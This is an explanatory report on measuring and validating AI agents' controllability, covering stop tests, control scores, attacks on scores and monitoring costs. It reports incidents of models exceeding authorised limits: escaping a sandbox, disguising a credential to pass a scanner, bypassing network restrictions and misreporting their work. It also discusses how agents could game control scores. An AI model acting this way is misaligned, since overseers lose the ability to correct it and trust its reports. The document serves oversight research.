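One response is to build tests from real conversations. LURE, a method by Ivanov and Africa (2026), replays realistic agent interactions and appends a test prompt. ShutdownMod does something similar with real coding sessions, although the stop request itself made them easier to recognise as tests. In December 2025, Williams, Raymond and Carroll described evaluations at OpenAI based on production data, also intended to avoid evaluation awareness. New conversations can keep replacing old ones, so a model is less likely to have seen the tests in training.

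Scoring ordinary runs avoids the problem of the agent recognising a test, because the users really do want it to stop. This is a good reason to record natural corrections, but ordinary runs rarely contain the situations that matter most. Suppose the agent has a strong reason to resist in one run in 500, for example because stopping would make it fail a task it has almost finished, and users try to stop 5% of those runs. The company would then observe one such conflict in 10,000 runs, or about one every ten months at 1,000 runs a month.

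A clean live record could therefore come from an agent that complies whenever little is at stake. ShutdownMod has a related limit, since it tests whether agents resist in order to finish an assigned task but doesn't test for goals that a model acquired in training. ShutdownMod suggests applying the method to models deliberately trained to have such goals. Staged tests are still the practical way to create these conflicts, even though an agent may recognise that it is being tested.

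### When the company optimises for the score

A control score can be reasonably accurate while nobody acts on it and become misleading when the company starts choosing agents by it. Suppose the company tries 20 configurations and keeps the one with the highest score. On average, the best of 20 normally distributed scores is 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. If the correlation between the score and real obedience is r, the expected gain in obedience is

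r × 1.87 standard deviations

With a correlation of 0.3, the gain is only 0.56 standard deviations. With a correlation of zero, the agent the company picks is on average no more obedient than one picked at random, even though its score is excellent.

Training on the score could do more damage because it can change how the score relates to controllability. An agent trained to raise Sahoo's belief component could learn to repeat whatever the operator believes, and would then no longer warn the operator when they were wrong. An agent could also split a large irreversible action into steps that each have a low irreversibility score. With a log-based score, it might learn to write frequent progress summaries and "safe to stop here" notes without becoming any more willing to stop.

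A stop test is harder to game than a log-based score because the agent has to actually stop, but it can still become too narrow. ShutdownMod has six published request wordings. A model trained on them might obey those six and still ignore Summer Yue's "Do not do that". The company should keep some wordings, situations and live corrections out of training and selection. If the training score rises but the held-out results don't improve, the agent has learned to raise its score without becoming more controllable.

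Engineers can game the score too. If managers reward a team for its average score, the team could raise it by enlarging the irreversibility budget or spacing its checkpoints further apart. Wallach and colleagues include such effects under consequential validity, which covers the effects of measuring something and using the result. The company should therefore have someone outside the team control these settings.

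### Attacks on the score

Outsiders may also want to change the score. Sahoo uses the term "denial-of-governance" for an attack that lowers the control score to force an agent into a restricted mode. An enemy who can't shoot down a drone might feed it strange data until its own software removes its access to tools. Sahoo also describes faking evidence that a good sensor is compromised, so that accurate beliefs are reset, and making a working drone look abnormal, so that the rest of the group isolates it.

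Taking the minimum of six components makes this attack easier, because the attacker has to lower only one. In a similar attack on the coding agent, someone who can post in the company's bug tracker might persuade the agent that a serious security flaw exists. If the engineer disagreed, the gap between the agent's and the engineer's confidence figures would grow, and the software would restrict the agent even though it would have obeyed every instruction.

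Sahoo suggests keeping the thresholds secret, varying them at random within approved ranges, and including these attacks in tests before deployment. Random thresholds would help against an attacker who wants to keep a compromised agent just above the alarm level, but not much against one who can push a component down to 0.1, which is below any reasonable threshold. Sahoo reports no experiment with these attacks or defences.

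A better defence might be to seek separate evidence before imposing a disruptive restriction. If the belief component falls, the software could send the agent a signed correction and limit it to reversible actions for a minute. An agent that follows the correction could continue under closer monitoring. This delay would be unsuitable if the agent could do serious harm within that minute.

### Interventions that hide the outcome

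If the software restricts an agent whenever its score is low, nobody sees what the agent would have done otherwise. Suppose 50 of the company's 1,000 runs have low scores, and the agent would have ignored a correction in 20 of those if left alone. The software hands all 50 to an engineer before that can happen. The agent ignores a correction in 10 of the other 950 runs.

| | Runs | Ignored a correction, as observed | Would have ignored one without the handover |
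|---|---|---|---|
| Low score | 50 | 0 (0%) | 20 (40%) |
| High score | 950 | 10 (1.1%) | 10 (1.1%) |

The observed data make the low-scoring runs look safer, even though the score has worked very well. A company might also make the opposite mistake and count all 50 handovers as prevented disasters, when the agent would have obeyed in 30 of those runs. Likewise, in Sahoo's invented mission, the commander resets one drone's beliefs five minutes after it partly ignores an order, so the story doesn't show whether the drone would have followed a second order without the reset.

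The simplest solution is to compute the score for a trial period without showing it to anyone or acting on it. If that is too risky, the company can leave a random sample of low-scoring runs unrestricted, provided the runs involve little risk and an engineer is ready to step in. Suppose it chooses 10 of the 50 and the agent ignores a correction in four. Multiplying by five gives the right total of 20, but the 95% interval for the rate is 12% to 74%, so the company would need several months of data.

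It could also let the intervention proceed while a copy of the run continues in a sandbox. Zhang, Wan and colleagues compared different choices from the same point this way, using a text-based environment they could restore exactly. A company's live systems are harder to copy, but testing a stop request requires only the agent's next reply.

### A validation study

The most direct evidence would come from a study that checks whether the score predicts how agents respond to real corrections. It could work as follows:

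1. Before the study starts, the company fixes the scoring formula, the grader and the analysis, and records the non-compliance rates from the pre-deployment test for each type of task.
2. During each run, the software saves the score continuously. When an authorised correction arrives, it freezes the last score from before the correction. A score computed from the finished log would already include the agent's response.
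3. The people correcting the agent don't see the score, and the software doesn't restrict the agent because of it.
4. The company adds some probes at random times, because users mostly correct agents that have already made a mistake.
5. People who can't see the score label each response as obeyed, partly obeyed or ignored. They record corrections that never reached the model separately, as failures of delivery.
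6. The company compares how well the score and the pre-deployment result predicted the responses.

A single pre-deployment rate gives every run the same probability, so it can't rank runs, and any score with some information would beat it. A fair comparison should therefore use the test's separate rates for short and long runs or for different tasks. The company should also include a simple average of recent live results, to check whether the control score does better merely because its data are newer.

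Suppose the agent ignores 50 of 1,000 corrections, and the pre-deployment test predicted it would ignore 2%. The control score was high before 800 of the corrections, and the agent ignored 16 of those. The score was low before the other 200, and the agent ignored 34 of those. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counting an ignored correction as 1 and an obeyed one as 0, so a lower Brier score is better.

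| Prediction | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Pre-deployment test, 2% for every run | 0.0484 |
| Recent live average, 5% for every run | 0.0475 |
| Control score, 2% if high and 17% if low | 0.0439 |

Here the control score reduces the error by 0.0045. Only 0.0009 of that comes from knowing the current average, and the rest from telling the runs apart. The company would have to estimate the 5%, the 2% and the 17% from earlier corrections, because fitting them to the same 1,000 would make the score look more accurate than it is. It should also check whether run length and task success predict disobedience equally well, in which case the control score adds nothing.

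A smaller study could show whether high- and low-scoring runs differ at all. If the true rates were 2% and 17%, and a fifth of the corrections came on low-scoring runs, about 180 independent corrections would give roughly an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Collecting them would take about two and a half months with 50 natural corrections and 20 live probes a month. Replays at 40 a day could provide 180 stop requests in under a week, so the company could start with replays and check the result against live corrections.

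Researchers could try a first version of this test on existing data. On Terminal-Bench, Qwen failed to register a stop in about a quarter of ShutdownMod's signed tests, so there are plenty of failures for a control score to predict. Researchers would score each recorded history up to the stop request and see whether low scores came before the failures. Because the 3,000 tests use only 50 tasks, they would have to hold out whole tasks when checking the predictions.

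The studies of control scores described above don't include this comparison, and ShutdownMod measures responses to stop requests without using a score to predict them. The closest precedent is work at OpenAI by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, who forecast rates for a whole model. A per-run control score has to identify the individual runs in which an agent will disobey. Wallach and colleagues add that people have to recheck validity in each new context, so a company that moved a validated score from its coding agent to one that handles refunds would need to repeat the study.

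## Which decisions each measurement can support

The company can't wait for a validation study before deciding what its coding agent may do. The table lists five questions it will face and how fully it can answer them with each measurement.

| Question | Can a pre-deployment test answer it? | Can a per-run score answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| May the company release this version? | Yes, for situations like the ones tested | Only after a limited trial has produced runs to score |
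| Did the agent obey on this run? | No | Yes, if someone gave it an instruction it could disobey |
| Is it less correctable than last week? | Only if the company repeats the same test | Not alone, because the tasks or the grader may have changed |
| Should its permissions shrink now? | It helps to set the starting permissions | A confirmed violation can justify it, but a low score is mainly a reason to look closer |
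| Would it yield in an emergency it has never met? | No, though staged emergencies reduce the doubt | No |

For the third question, the company can use the fixed probes that it repeats every week.

The fourth decision also depends on how much time restrictions and repairs take. Suppose an engineer expects to correct the agent once during a run. If the agent ignores the correction, the repairs take 20 hours. Restricting the agent beforehand takes one hour and prevents the damage. Restriction therefore saves time on average if the chance of an ignored correction is above 1/20, or 5%. In the hypothetical validation data, the agent ignored 17% of corrections on low-scoring runs and 2% on high-scoring ones, so the company should restrict it only on low-scoring runs. Without such data, the company can't tell whether a score of 0.4 corresponds to a chance above or below 5%.

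This calculation is unsuitable when the possible harm is irreversible. Srivastava holds that a small expected loss never makes a prohibited or irreversible harm acceptable, and a company that could lose its customers' only database should probably follow the same rule.

### The release that OpenAI shelved

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorisation, or for telling users what work it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model sometimes carried on without asking permission and relied on external tools when this was unsafe.

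A pre-deployment test suits this decision because one sufficiently bad result is enough to block a release, although a clean result leaves all the doubts about sample size and realism. But the press accounts, which draw on a Wall Street Journal report, give no failure rate, number of trials or passing threshold, so outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short. They also don't describe how it responded to stop requests, and an agent that never asks permission might still stop immediately when told to.

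Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the same tests found the model had become better at avoiding "model laziness", or giving up before finishing a task. Jain said it is difficult to balance keeping an agent in scope with letting it push through obstacles. A company that chose its agent by task success alone could easily pick the version that exceeds its authority.

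Because the model gives inaccurate accounts of its own work, a grader answering the second question in the table can't rely on the agent's closing summary to decide whether it obeyed. Where possible, the grader should also check the files themselves.

### Incidents during testing and training

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that existing pre-deployment evaluations had missed in an internal model that can work for very long periods. In one internal evaluation, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, but the benchmark's instructions were to post them on GitHub. The model followed the benchmark's instructions, spending an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then publishing the results. Earlier models had given up instead. In another case, the model disguised a credential to get it past a security scanner and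 openly stated that purpose.

OpenAI paused internal use of the model. It built new evaluations from the failures, trained the model to remember instructions better on long runs, and added a monitor that reads the whole trajectory. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. OpenAI restored limited access after these changes.

To check the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of environments in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be of low severity. That judgment is debatable, because one missed action was a command that would have killed every process the model had permission to kill. It did no harm only because it timed out. Replays also don't always reproduce the original misbehaviour, so a replay without misbehaviour may provide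 no evidence about the safeguards.

OpenAI reports no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored access. It doesn't say how many sessions that covers, so outsiders can't put an upper bound on the rate per session.

This is good evidence that a company needs monitoring as well as tests before release. It measures only part of controllability, because the failures concern restrictions, nobody reports sending the model a stop request, and a pause by the monitor is imposed from outside the model.

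Mint describes a later incident with a different research model. On 20 September, during training, an agent that was supposed to work offline got around a network restriction and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. If those two and a half hours began at the alert, detection took 15 of roughly 165 minutes. A monitor twice as fast would have stopped the run seven or eight minutes sooner, while software that paused the run at the alert would have stopped it up to two and a half hours sooner. OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

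There were other incidents before release. Digital Trends reports that OpenAI agents escaped a cybersecurity evaluation and gained access to the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Rai mentions that an experimental model accessed an Australian health system database. OpenAI was still reviewing what its newer models had done during testing, and said it could uncover more incidents. Late discovery is a problem for any operator because the agent keeps running in the meantime. At 1,000 runs a month, a two-month delay means another 2,000 runs.

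These accounts show that the release date is a poor time to start scoring an agent's runs. The agent can cause damage as soon as it has tools that might reach outside systems, so the company should start recording and scoring its runs then, even if the agent is still in training. None of the accounts includes a controllability score, though, so they don't show that such a score would have given an earlier warning.

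### Checking an agent for a limited number of steps

The theoretical version of the last question in the table is whether anyone could prove that an agent will always accept correction. Nayebi proves that no algorithm can answer this correctly for every possible agent and environment.

The proof uses the halting problem. An agent could run some computer program and disable its own off switch if the program ever finishes. To predict whether this agent will misbehave, a checker has to know whether the program will finish, and no algorithm can determine that for all programs. The theorem rules out a checker that works on every agent, but someone could still prove that a particular simple agent is safe.

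Nayebi then limits the question to a fixed number of steps, called the horizon. The checker runs many simulations of the agent in its environment, each for that many steps, and counts how often the agent violates corrigibility. The computing time stays manageable if the horizon isn't too long. The checker can also add noise to the results to protect private data.

The result assumes that the checker has a complete description of the agent and its environment and can simulate both. A coding agent's environment includes engineers, websites and other companies' servers, and nobody can simulate those exactly. The horizon also has to be long enough for the dangerous behavior to occur. OpenAI's model needed an hour to find the weakness in its sandbox, so a 30-minute check would have missed it.

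Nayebi defines a safe agent as one with zero probability of a violation within the horizon, but the procedure in the proof declares an agent safe if its estimated violation rate is below 1/4. An agent that violated corrigibility in 10% of simulations would therefore usually pass, given enough simulations. Lowering the threshold wouldn't fully solve this, because sampling can't distinguish a rate of zero from a very small one. It can only put an upper limit on the rate, as in an ordinary stop test.

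A related theorem in Nayebi's paper covers gradual loss of control. A meter starts at 0 and can rise to 1 as people lose oversight of the agent. If the agent otherwise behaves as designed, the chance that the meter exceeds a level λ within T steps is at most

exp(−λ² ÷ 2T)

For a level of 0.9 and 100 steps, this limit is 99.6%, so the theorem rules out almost nothing.

Nayebi concludes that practical oversight has to restrict which agents people build, accept statistical guarantees, or rely on detection and response. The company should plan for the agent possibly refusing in an emergency that nobody has seen before. The company can regularly test whether its engineers can revoke the agent's credentials and kill its processes, since this test doesn't depend on predicting the agent's behaviour.

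### Guidance, law and costs

Official guidance doesn't yet tell a company how to do this monitoring. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, draws on three workshops and 87 papers. It divides monitoring into six categories: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. None is specifically about whether an operator can stop or correct a system, although a company could place that question under functionality or security.

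The report records practitioners' views and doesn't set a standard. Participants asked how often to monitor and how often to re-evaluate, and one asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" Some said it was unclear what to do after a monitor found something unusual. The correct answers needed to check a grader often arrive late or not at all, and logs may be scattered across several systems.

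Research offers limited help. *Beyond Component Testing* classified 262 papers. Of these, 105 mainly concern agents' behaviour and only 14 concern temporal validity, which includes changes in behaviour over long runs and after updates.

Article 72 of the European Union's AI Act will require providers of high-risk AI systems to collect and analyse data on the systems' performance throughout their lifetime. Article 14 will require a design that lets the people overseeing a system interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure. An amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now start on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

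Whether a system counts as high-risk depends mostly on what it is for. A coding agent often won't count, but an agent that screens job applicants normally would. The Act doesn't prescribe a controllability score, but records of stop tests would be sensible evidence for both duties. Separate EU rules already require makers of medical devices to monitor their products after sale.

Rao and colleagues also report that cost leads some organisations to avoid monitoring, and that long agent tasks are especially expensive to monitor. They give no figures, but a rough calculation shows what drives the cost of grading. If a run has sixty steps of equal length and the agent rereads its whole history at each step, it reads 1 + 2 + … + 60 = 1,830 steps' worth of text in total.

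| When a model reads the trajectory | Extra text | Share of what the agent reads |
|---|---|---|
| Once, after the run | 60 | 3% |
| Every ten steps | 210 | 11% |
| After every step | 1,830 | 100% |

Using a smaller grading model, or reusing text the model has already processed, would reduce the compute needed. The middle option uses little compute, but the agent can take up to ten actions before the monitor detects anything.

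Staff time is likely to be the larger expense. If an engineer needs ten minutes per run, reading all 1,000 of a month's runs takes 167 hours. Reading the 24 that a grader might flag and a random 50 of the others takes about 12 hours. The company has to reserve that time in advance, because under Srivastava's proposed rules a signal that nobody reviews doesn't count as monitored.

Logged trajectories may also contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent, which makes it harder to send them to an outside reviewer or a grading service.

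### One procedure from release to retest

A combined procedure needs a fixed set of possible decisions. Srivastava proposes five: deploy the system, restrict it, escalate the decision to someone with more authority, fix the problem and retest, or stop the system.

His invented example is a customer-service agent that may issue refunds up to a limit. In 3 of 20 tests, text planted in a document led it to attempt a larger refund. None of 25 forced attempts to issue one succeeded, but the true success rate could still be as high as 13.7%, above the company's 10% maximum. The company therefore added a check on the server, outside the model. An independent reviewer then forced another 60 attempts, none of which succeeded, and the upper bound fell to 6.0%.

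The company in the example then starts a 30-day pilot on 5% of tickets. Running an unreliable agent less often doesn't make it more controllable. Srivastava points out that the 5% only limits how many customers the agent can affect, and that the server check blocks the harmful refund.

The coding company could combine its measurements in a similar way. The numbers here are also invented.

1. **Set the baseline.** The company fixes the version and decides that the agent may ignore at most 1% of stop requests. The agent stops in all 300 independent tests on ordinary coding tasks, which gives an upper bound of 1.0%. It also stops in all 60 staged database migrations, but there the bound is 4.9%. The company releases the agent for ordinary work and requires human approval for every migration.

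2. **Start with a trial.** For the first month, software scores every run but doesn't act on the score. The company repeats its fixed probes every week. Engineers also practise cutting the agent off, and they time themselves. If all ten drills succeed, the true success rate could still be as low as 69%, by the interval that Srivastava uses, so they should keep practising.

3. **Restrict the run.** In week six, an engineer tells the agent to leave the billing folder alone, and it edits a file there. The software immediately removes its write access for that run. One confirmed violation is enough for this, even if the run's overall score is 0.9.

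4. **Find out how far the problem extends.** The company replays the run 20 times from just before the edit, and the agent breaks the restriction in eight of the replays. The weekly stop probes look normal, but they don't test restrictions. Until the company knows more, the agent may not work unsupervised in any repository with a protected folder.

5. **Fix the cause.** The trajectory shows that the software had condensed the conversation and dropped the instruction. Engineers now store restrictions separately and add them back after each condensing. They also block writes to protected folders at the level of the file system, so that the restriction holds even if the agent ignores it.

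6. **Retest.** In 20 replays of the failed run, the agent now leaves the folder alone every time. This still allows a failure rate of up to 13.9% in that situation, so the company also runs 300 independent tests with other folders, wordings and tasks. It turns off the write block for these tests, because otherwise the agent could ignore every restriction without changing a file. It then tests the block separately by trying to write to protected folders directly.

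7. **Renew the permission.** The fix has changed the software around the model, so the company also repeats the 300 stop tests from the baseline. If the agent passes both sets, it may work unsupervised in those repositories again. The new results get their own expiry date and list of changes that would require another test, and the billing-folder case joins the weekly probes.
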